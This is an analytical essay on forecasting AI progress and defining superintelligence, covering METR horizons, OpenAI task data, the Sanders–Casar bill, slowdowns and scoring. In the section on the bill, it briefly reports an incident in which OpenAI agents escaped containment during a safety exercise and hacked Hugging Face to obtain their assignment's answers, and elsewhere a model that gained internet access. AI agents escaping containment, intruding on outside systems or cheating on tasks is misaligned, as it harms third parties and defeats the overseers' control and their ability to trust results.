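If AI's horizon on real work doubles as fast as its horizon on METR's tasks, forecasters who relied on the tests would be too early by roughly two years at most. At four months per doubling, a hundredfold gap would take about 27 months to make up (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings), and the 33-fold gap at OpenAI would take about 20 months. If the horizon on real work doubles more slowly, the delay grows the further ahead the forecast looks.

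Naam says it is doubling more slowly. Between June and October 2026, he finds, the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's published rates are consistent with this. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. The same rough calculation as before gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
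|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On these figures, the length of tasks AI completes about half the time grew a lot, but the length it completes reliably hardly grew. That would be good evidence for both Naam and Marcus. Forecasts depend heavily on how fast the reliable length grows. If AI had an 80% success rate on 16-minute tasks in October 2026 and that length doubled every four months, it would reach the same rate on month-long tasks (160 hours) in late 2029. With a doubling time of eight months it would do so in late 2032, and with 19 months, in 2041.

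But the 19-month figure is very sensitive to small errors, because the 80% horizon lies far below the two ranges used to calculate it. If agents had completed 16% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would have been 3 minutes, and growth since then would have been faster than METR's trend. Naam used more of OpenAI's data than these two ranges, but he measured growth over only four months. METR's trend predicts just one doubling in that time, and a change in the kind of work could easily hide it.

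OpenAI warns that researchers may give models different tasks as the models improve. It had already found in September that its staff were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer work. If the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length, success rates understate how much the models have improved. A shift toward tasks the models already do well could instead overstate the improvement. Staff had begun using agents much more for monitoring training runs and for technical help, and iXBT gives success rates of 79% for monitoring runs and 72% for answering technical questions, among the highest OpenAI reported.

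Naam has shown convincingly that the real work tasks AI can complete reliably are much shorter than the headline time horizons. His evidence for claiming that the gap is widening covers only a short period and has several possible explanations. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so performance on real work was improving quickly by at least one measure.

### Proofs, puzzles and paid work

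AI's most impressive results of 2026 came in mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures in analysis. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture the same month, according to the mathematician Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). That conjecture concerns how many edges a path needs to link two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

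These results required remarkable ability but not much reliability. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems before posting 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The company reported solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. Mathematicians can use a system that fails nine times in ten because a failed proof does little harm once somebody spots the error, but a company would soon replace an accounting system that failed that often.

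Progress on puzzles was just as fast. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player in unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The test's designers meant it to measure learning in new situations, so the rise is evidence that AI has gained more than specialist knowledge. But each environment has a definite solution, and the 30-point difference shows how much a result can depend on the software around the model.

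The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues built in 2025 from real paid freelance projects, comes closer to ordinary work. Evaluators judge whether an agent's work would serve a client at least as well as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This rise is the best evidence against the view that AI is improving only at tasks a computer can score, although Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects.

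In the spring, Marcus predicted that Mythos Preview would score under 20% on the index, and perhaps under 10%. He may have been right about that model, but about six months later a newer one scored over 40%. Anyone who took his prediction as a sign of slow progress would have been badly wrong.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on its own work against a stricter standard, the one it expects its employees to meet. None met it on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

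The same study gives unusually direct evidence on whether test results predict performance in real work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but when Epoch AI's staff graded the models' work by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Models with similar index scores can thus differ greatly in the quality of their work. The index may still be a decent guide to progress over several years, since the models of 2026 are better than those of 2023 at nearly everything.

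A low pass rate can also make an AI look less useful than it is. Work worth 82% of what Epoch AI expects may save an employee many hours, even though it would fail a test of whether the AI could replace that employee. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such help can speed up research a lot.

### Why checkable answers make training easier

AI has advanced fastest mostly in fields where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a formal proof. A computer might grade 10,000 attempts in an afternoon, but an expert who spent an hour on each would need about five years of full-time work. Experts also disagree, and a model can learn to please them without doing the job better.

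Some results take much longer to judge. A researcher may need months to learn whether a new direction was worth pursuing. Patel's conversation with Grant Sanderson raises the possibility that it could take mathematicians a century to recognize the value of a new concept. Epoch AI cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much as the mathematics and programming it measured.

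Even within one subject, progress depends on the kind of problem. Sanderson told Patel that AI could already solve the geometry problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, in as little as 19 seconds, largely by brute force. It still struggled with combinatorics, where problems are more playful and harder to train for. He also thought AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by connecting two fields it knew well, such as number theory and quantum physics. He argued that this would be weak evidence of how well AI could do office work, since a job like video editing doesn't usually require such connections.

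OpenAI's data show similar variation within AI research. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, even though such code can be checked, so being checkable isn't enough to make a task easy for AI. That code has to work with a large existing system, so knowledge of the system may matter more than programming skill.

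METR tried to measure judgment directly in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers, who found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. Judgment seems to be improving too, though there are too few tasks to tell how fast.

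Many of the ideas behind OpenAI's latest models also came from people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while some in pretraining said they had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent. The company's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing what to investigate, but one was not at all confident this would last.

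### What each side expects next

If METR's trend continues, AI should be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month, with a 50% success rate, by about the middle of 2027. This assumes that AI could complete 16-hour tasks at that rate in May 2026 and that the task length keeps doubling every four months. In April, Lee extrapolated using the older doubling time of six or seven months and got 2028.

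Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expects AI's progress in mathematics to be a preview of its progress in AI research. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he describes how a modest improvement in one model's ability to predict text was followed by a series of answers to long-standing mathematical questions. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027", because AI researchers, like mathematicians, have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He also expects further improvements in prediction to bring new abilities, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be, which is a reason not to trust forecasts of any particular skill.

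Naam expects AI to keep falling further behind such forecasts on real work. Starting from 16 minutes, OpenAI's 80% horizon would reach about two hours by October 2027 if it followed METR's trend, but only about 25 minutes if it doubled every 19 months. Marcus expects growth to run into limits, such as shortages of chips and energy or problems that computers can't check. In the spring he thought AI would be able to replace few whole jobs for now. Zhang Peng expected AI to pass people in some respects by 2030 while trailing in many others. The uneven results of 2026 fit that view well, but the jump on the Remote Labor Index suggests that some of the weaknesses may disappear sooner than he thought.

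Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the models' weak results on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

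## Why vague definitions make the forecasts hard to test

Even if METR found a reliable way to measure open-ended work, forecasters could disagree about whether the same results showed that superintelligence had arrived, because they mean different things by the word. Zhang Peng made this complaint in 2025, and it also applies to many of the forecasts that include a year.

### What each standard requires

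Sam Altman has used several standards. In September 2025, he meant AI that makes discoveries people can't make on their own (Fortune, 2025). That December, on the Big Technology Podcast, he offered a much stricter "candidate definition" (quoted in Windows Central), under which a superintelligent system would do a better job than any person as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. An AI that excelled only at theory might meet the September standard, but the December standard could take far longer to meet because a president has to judge people, handle crises and stick to plans for years.

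Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill includes a definition of artificial superintelligence and carries prison sentences of up to 20 years. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes artificial superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one that has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity".

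Three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary for their first announcement, had set a lower bar. Its definition included any system that could "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is roughly AGI, and a lawyer could argue that it covers models already on sale.

News reports added more definitions. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's text defines superintelligence as a system that beats people in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) omits "most" and describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The choice between domains and tasks also matters, because most tasks are short and an AI could beat people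 at most of them while being unable to do most jobs. None of these wordings specifies whether the humans are average adults or the best in their field.

The second half of the definition is about danger rather than skill. An AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity would count as superintelligent under the Act even if it were worse than people at most other work. Such an AI would not meet Bostrom's definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The incident is alarming, but it is little evidence that the agents were better than people in most domains.

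The Act would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence. One is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that this already describes current models. It points out that the sponsors said in their press release that AI models can automate research to build smarter AI. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. But Reason found the term only once in the bill's text, without a definition.

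Lawmakers have some reason to use broad definitions, because they want to act before the dangerous system exists. But a threshold that AI may already have crossed is of little use to a forecaster.

| Standard | Range of work | Margin over people | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds them | Humans, not specified further |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least equal | Top experts |
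| AI Futures Project, ASI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | The best human |
| Altman, September 2025 | Scientific discovery | Does what people can't do alone | Humans, not specified further |
| Altman, December 2025 | Three very senior jobs | Any | The best person for the job |
| Zhang, September 2025 | No list, but "many" weak areas would rule a system out | None given | "Human intelligence levels" |
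| The Act, 23 September 2026 | Most domains | Any | Humans, not specified further |

The standard for superintelligence can vary enormously depending on whom the AI is compared with. Mowshowitz describes the usual meaning as AI that does approximately everything better than "you", so the standard depends on the reader. The *Yicai Global* columnists require it to outperform organizations of tens of thousands of top experts. Altman's December definition compares it with one person, although a president can do very little without an organization.

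Most of these standards also don't specify how reliable a system must be. The TED-AI test comes closest, since a system that often fails at a job hasn't automated it completely. Bostrom's definition sets no limit on cost, so it would include a system that spent a billion dollars on each answer, whereas the AI Futures Project limits how much computing power a TED-AI may use. The definitions refer to cognitive performance, so they mostly exclude physical work. A system might therefore qualify as superintelligent but be unable to install a sink, even though a forecast of "full automation" may require that kind of work.

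A definition of superintelligence has to settle at least six things: the range of tasks, the margin, the comparison, reliability, cost and physical work. Even two options for each would give 64 possible definitions.

### A test case for December 2030

Imagine that by December 2030 nobody has slowed AI development. AI beats experts at mathematics, programming and most desk tasks, but it usually fails at long, messy projects, such as running a clinical trial or reorganizing a hospital department. The main forecasts would fare as follows.

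| Forecast | Result in December 2030 |
|---|---|
| Altman, 2025: models by 2030 that do things people can't | Right |
| Altman, February 2026: perhaps a couple of years from early versions of true superintelligence | Right if an "early version" may have large weaknesses, wrong by his definition of December 2025 |
| Zhang, 2025: ahead in one or several aspects, far behind in many areas | Right if long projects count as "many areas" |
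| Patel: as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Wrong |
| AI Futures Project: SAR probably in 2027 | Probably wrong, because AI research includes long, untidy projects |
| AI Futures Project: 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | No TED-AI, so the lower figures score better |
| Son: ASI could exist by 2035 | Not yet due |
| Erdil: median of 2040 for full automation | Not yet due |

The remarks Altman and Zhang made in September 2025 could both turn out to be right. If AI proved many new theorems but botched several clinical trials, Altman could cite the theorems and Zhang the trials. Altman's remark would be wrong only if AI did nothing that people can't, and Zhang's only if AI had few large weaknesses left. Most plausible outcomes lie between these two, so the men weren't really making opposing predictions.

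How well AI does in this example depends on whether we count tasks, jobs or domains. Suppose there are 20 professions, each made up of 70% short tasks, where AI is ahead, and 30% long projects, where it isn't. AI is then ahead in 70% of all work, which satisfies "most tasks" in the Act. But it fails the TED-AI test because it can't fully replace people in any of the 20 professions. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" is ambiguous here. If medicine is a domain, a reader has to decide whether an AI that diagnoses better than any doctor but can't run a clinical trial has outperformed humans in it.

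Patel and the AI Futures Project look worst here, partly because they committed to more. They deserve credit for that, which a simple count of hits and misses would hide. Altman's claim that AI would do things people can't was much less likely to prove wrong.

### A choice no company will face

The AI Futures Project has done more than anyone else in this debate to define its terms, but its main forecast for 2027 still depends on a company's preference, which outsiders can't see. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by whether a company would prefer AI alone to the best human researchers without AI. Companies won't have to choose, because they will have both. A company may also keep its researchers for years after they stop being useful for research, either to check the AI's work or to keep them from joining a competitor.

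If asked whether their company has a SAR, the managers would have strong reasons to give a convenient answer. A company selling shares might want investors to think it has one. If something like the Sanders and Casar bill became law, the same company would want to deny it, because automating AI research is one of the traits the bill would ban. The managers might also honestly disagree. Anthropic's staff already differ a lot over how much AI helps them today, which should be an easier question.

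TED-AI has a different problem, which is that it has more than one definition. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues describe it both as AI that "can automate all white-collar work" and as AI "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks". An AI as good as an ordinary accountant could automate ordinary accounting without matching the best accountants, and an AI that beat the best accountants could be too expensive to replace ordinary ones. The project's own test of 95% of remote jobs is a third definition. Lifland and colleagues probably think AI would meet all three at about the same time, and they may be right, but if it met them a year apart, a forecast of "before 2028" could be true under one definition and false under another.

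### Forecasts that a slowdown would leave untested

The group's forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition matters more than it would in most years, because in 2026 several of the people who could slow AI down were trying to do so.

Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the legislative proposals he made on 30 November, which include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

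OpenAI has already paused some of its work twice. Axios reported on 18 August that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Whether a delay counts as "substantial" could decide whether the forecast is judged correct. Suppose a company would otherwise reach a SAR in September 2027. A six-week delay moves that to about the middle of October, and the forecast still comes true. But if the company needs three more generations of models and waits 60 to 90 days before starting on each, the delay is 180 to 270 days, and the SAR arrives between March and June 2028. A critic could then call the forecast wrong, and the forecasters could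 reply that its condition had not been met. Neither side could prove the other wrong unless everyone had accepted a threshold for "substantial" beforehand.

Lifland and colleagues are urging companies to pause or slow down, and if they succeed, their forecast can't be tested. This is no reason to suspect them, since a doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking also never finds out whether the prediction of lung cancer was right.

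A subtler difficulty remains even if nobody slows down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a conditional forecast may not answer the causal question that people care about. The two come apart here because governments and companies are more likely to slow down if AI is advancing quickly. Take 100 imaginary versions of 2027, and suppose that in 50 of them AI is on course for a SAR that year. The warning signs lead to a slowdown in 30 of those 50, but in only 5 of the other 50:

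| | Slowdown | No slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| On course for a SAR in 2027 | 30 | 20 |
| Not on course | 5 | 45 |

A SAR appears in 20 of the 65 versions without a slowdown, or 31%. A forecaster who correctly gave a SAR a 50% chance if nobody intervened would look overconfident, because somebody did intervene in most of the cases where one would have appeared. The numbers are invented, but the bias should exist whenever fast progress makes a slowdown more likely.

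### Standards that move

People also revise a standard once a machine meets it. On the podcast where he proposed his strict definition of superintelligence, Altman suggested everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". OpenAI had been trying to build AGI since it was founded, but he admitted that "we never defined that" and described a fuzzy period in which some people think AGI exists and others don't. He wanted to move on to superintelligence and define it properly.

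The same could easily happen again. AI's results in mathematics arguably made it superintelligent in 2026 by Altman's looser standard of September 2025, yet few people describe today's models that way. He could use that standard to claim that his forecast came true years early, even though it has not yet come true by his December definition.

People can move the bar honestly. Before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was reasonable to suspect that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess at that level. Deep Blue won without it, and people learned that chess was a worse test than they had thought. A sceptic can say in good faith that the proofs of 2026 have taught us the same about proofs. But no evidence could change the view of a sceptic who says this after every success, or of an enthusiast who finds early signs of superintelligence in each new model.

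Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump uses "superintelligence" for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Under that definition, superintelligence arrived decades ago.

### What surveys ask

Wording alone can shift AI researchers' forecasts by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 45 years. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median was 122 years. Both groups were told to consider what was feasible and ignore how soon anyone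 would adopt it.

The gap was 77 years, though the two milestones should be nearly the same. One plausible reason is the order of the questions. People in the occupations group had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Having thought about jobs that are hard to automate, they may well have given a later date than people who considered "every task" in the abstract.

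Grace's team repeated the questions in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Both medians were earlier than in 2022, when they had been 2060 and 2164, but they were still 69 years apart. Depending on which median they quoted, people could use the same survey to argue that experts do or don't expect human-level AI within a generation.

Those answers predate nearly all the evidence that moved Patel and Christiano, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. The wording problem remains, however. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and it is unclear whether a deliberate pause would count as a disruption.

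### What markets can settle

Forecasting sites and prediction markets need stricter definitions because someone eventually has to decide which forecasts were right. In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about the first general AI system and set four requirements for it. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, score at least 75% on every subject in a large set of exam questions and 90% on average, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

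Almost anyone could check the results of these four tests, which is a great advantage over a SAR. But the tests don't measure what most people want to know. An AI that had cured several diseases would fail if it had no robot hands to assemble the model car. An AI that passed all four tests might still be useless at managing a project. The exam and programming questions, which looked demanding in 2020, now look easy. The tests are also designed for AGI, and applying the same approach to superintelligence would require tests that no human can pass but that humans can still mark.

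Precise criteria also attract people who look for loopholes. Astral Codex Ten complains that traders on prediction markets constantly game the resolution criteria. Markets have also been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone when the condition isn't met. In a market on whether a SAR would arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed down, traders might argue at length about Amodei's waiting period and then have their money refunded.

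AI forecasters avoid the refunds, and they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the AIs were still behind top human forecasters on conditional questions. Nobody has shown that skill at predicting elections carries over to a milestone with no precedent.

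AI forecasters need precise questions too. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger wanted to know whether a new project to end respiratory infections would succeed. To get a usable answer, he asked an AI how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The AI put this at 7%, partly because the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the population and the pandemic had distorted recent figures. The question might therefore be impossible to resolve, even though it had a number and a date. Forecasts of TED-AI have the same weakness, because nobody has measured how well top human experts perform across virtually all cognitive tasks.

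### Scoring 35% and 65%

Suppose all these difficulties went away and everyone agreed at the end of 2027 on whether a TED-AI existed. The usual way to judge a probability is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

score = (*p* − *o*)².

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores 1. The two ends of the AI Futures Project's range would score as follows, with 50% for comparison:

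| Forecast | TED-AI arrives before 2028 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |

If one forecaster says 35% and another says 65%, their scores will differ by 0.30 whatever happens, but a single result is weak evidence of who had the better judgment. Even if the true chance was 35%, the forecaster who said 65% would win 35% of the time. To be 95% sure that the better of two such forecasters came out ahead, a judge would need nearly 30 independent questions of the same kind, but superintelligence will arrive at most once.

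The choice of definition affects the score as much as the forecast does. If AI can automate ordinary office work at the end of 2027 but can't beat top experts, the forecaster who said 65% scores 0.12 under one of the project's two descriptions of TED-AI and 0.42 under the other. Under either description, changing the forecast from 65% to 35% would change the score by the same amount.

A judge also can't score a range, because it isn't a single probability. The group's members could each be scored if they published their own numbers, but almost any result will seem compatible with a joint forecast of "35–65%". Their individual forecasts for the AC and similar milestones are more useful because they give dates for 10%, 50% and 90% probability, which observers can compare with events year by year.

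### Planning without a definition

Mowshowitz accepts that these milestones are blurry but still thinks they are useful. He argues that people should prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving by then. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

General preparation for superintelligent AI doesn't require an exact definition of it. A company that wants to stop thieves from copying its best model doesn't need to know whether the model will be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) or a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Cities likewise prepare for major earthquakes without agreeing on the exact magnitude that makes one major.

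Mowshowitz could also argue that exact definitions matter little if progress is very fast. He expects a company with a SAR to get quickly to a TED-AI or a full ASI. AI would then meet nearly all the definitions within a short period, and which one it met first would have little practical importance. If the feedback loop is weak, however, the same milestones could be many years apart. Readers who want to test whether an intelligence explosion is coming therefore need exact definitions most, even though the people who expect one need them least.

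A vague term is much less useful in a plan that relies on it to trigger action. A judge can't send someone to prison for building a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance" without deciding which humans it must exceed. Amodei's waiting period would need a test for which models are powerful enough to require it. Vagueness also makes it easy to put off preparation. If a government intends to act when AGI arrives, but AGI arrives over a period with no clear boundaries, the government has no definite moment to act.

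### Questions with clearer answers

Forecasts would be easier to test if the questions specified in advance what tasks the AI must do, what its performance will be compared with, who will judge the result, and the date. Each question would be narrower than "when will superintelligence arrive?", but several together would cover most of what people mean by superintelligence.

- **For Altman and Zhang.** A panel lists 20 fields of work now and sets three-month projects in each. In how many fields will AI do worse than the median professional in December 2030? An optimist might answer 2 and someone who shares Zhang's doubts might answer 12, and they couldn't both be right.
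- **For TED-AI.** An independent body picks 100 remote jobs at random from official statistics. By the end of 2027, in how many can AI do all the work for three months, at no more than the usual salary, so that employers who don't know who did it are equally satisfied?
- **For a SAR.** An AI company gives the same research problems and the same computing power to a group of its best researchers without AI and to AI without people. Which makes more progress in three months, according to an outside evaluator such as METR?

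The SAR experiment would be expensive because the company would have to take AI away from its best people for three months. METR has found that programmers who expect AI to help them are reluctant to work without it. A two-week version with fewer people would be more practical, but it would miss the long projects on which AI is weakest.

Whoever runs these tests should keep the projects secret, or companies will train on similar ones. The panel should also settle its list before anyone knows what the next models are good at.

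Slowdowns need separate treatment. Instead of one forecast with a condition attached, a forecaster can give three numbers: the chance of a slowdown, the chance of a SAR without one, and the chance of a SAR despite one. Suppose these are 40%, 60% and 15%. The overall chance of a SAR is then

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.42.

That 42% can be scored whatever governments and companies do. The definition of a slowdown still affects the other two numbers, so it should be based on something people can look up, such as a legal limit on training or a fall in the computing power the three largest developers use for training.

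Asking about several thresholds also helps. The AI forecaster that gave 7% for halving the rate of colds suggested asking next about a smaller reduction, such as a quarter. For the 100 remote jobs, a forecaster could give separate dates for 50, 80 and 95 of them. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion should put those dates close together, and someone who expects AI to keep large weaknesses should put many years between the dates for 80 and 95. The result for 50 jobs would probably be known well before 2030, early enough for people to change their plans.
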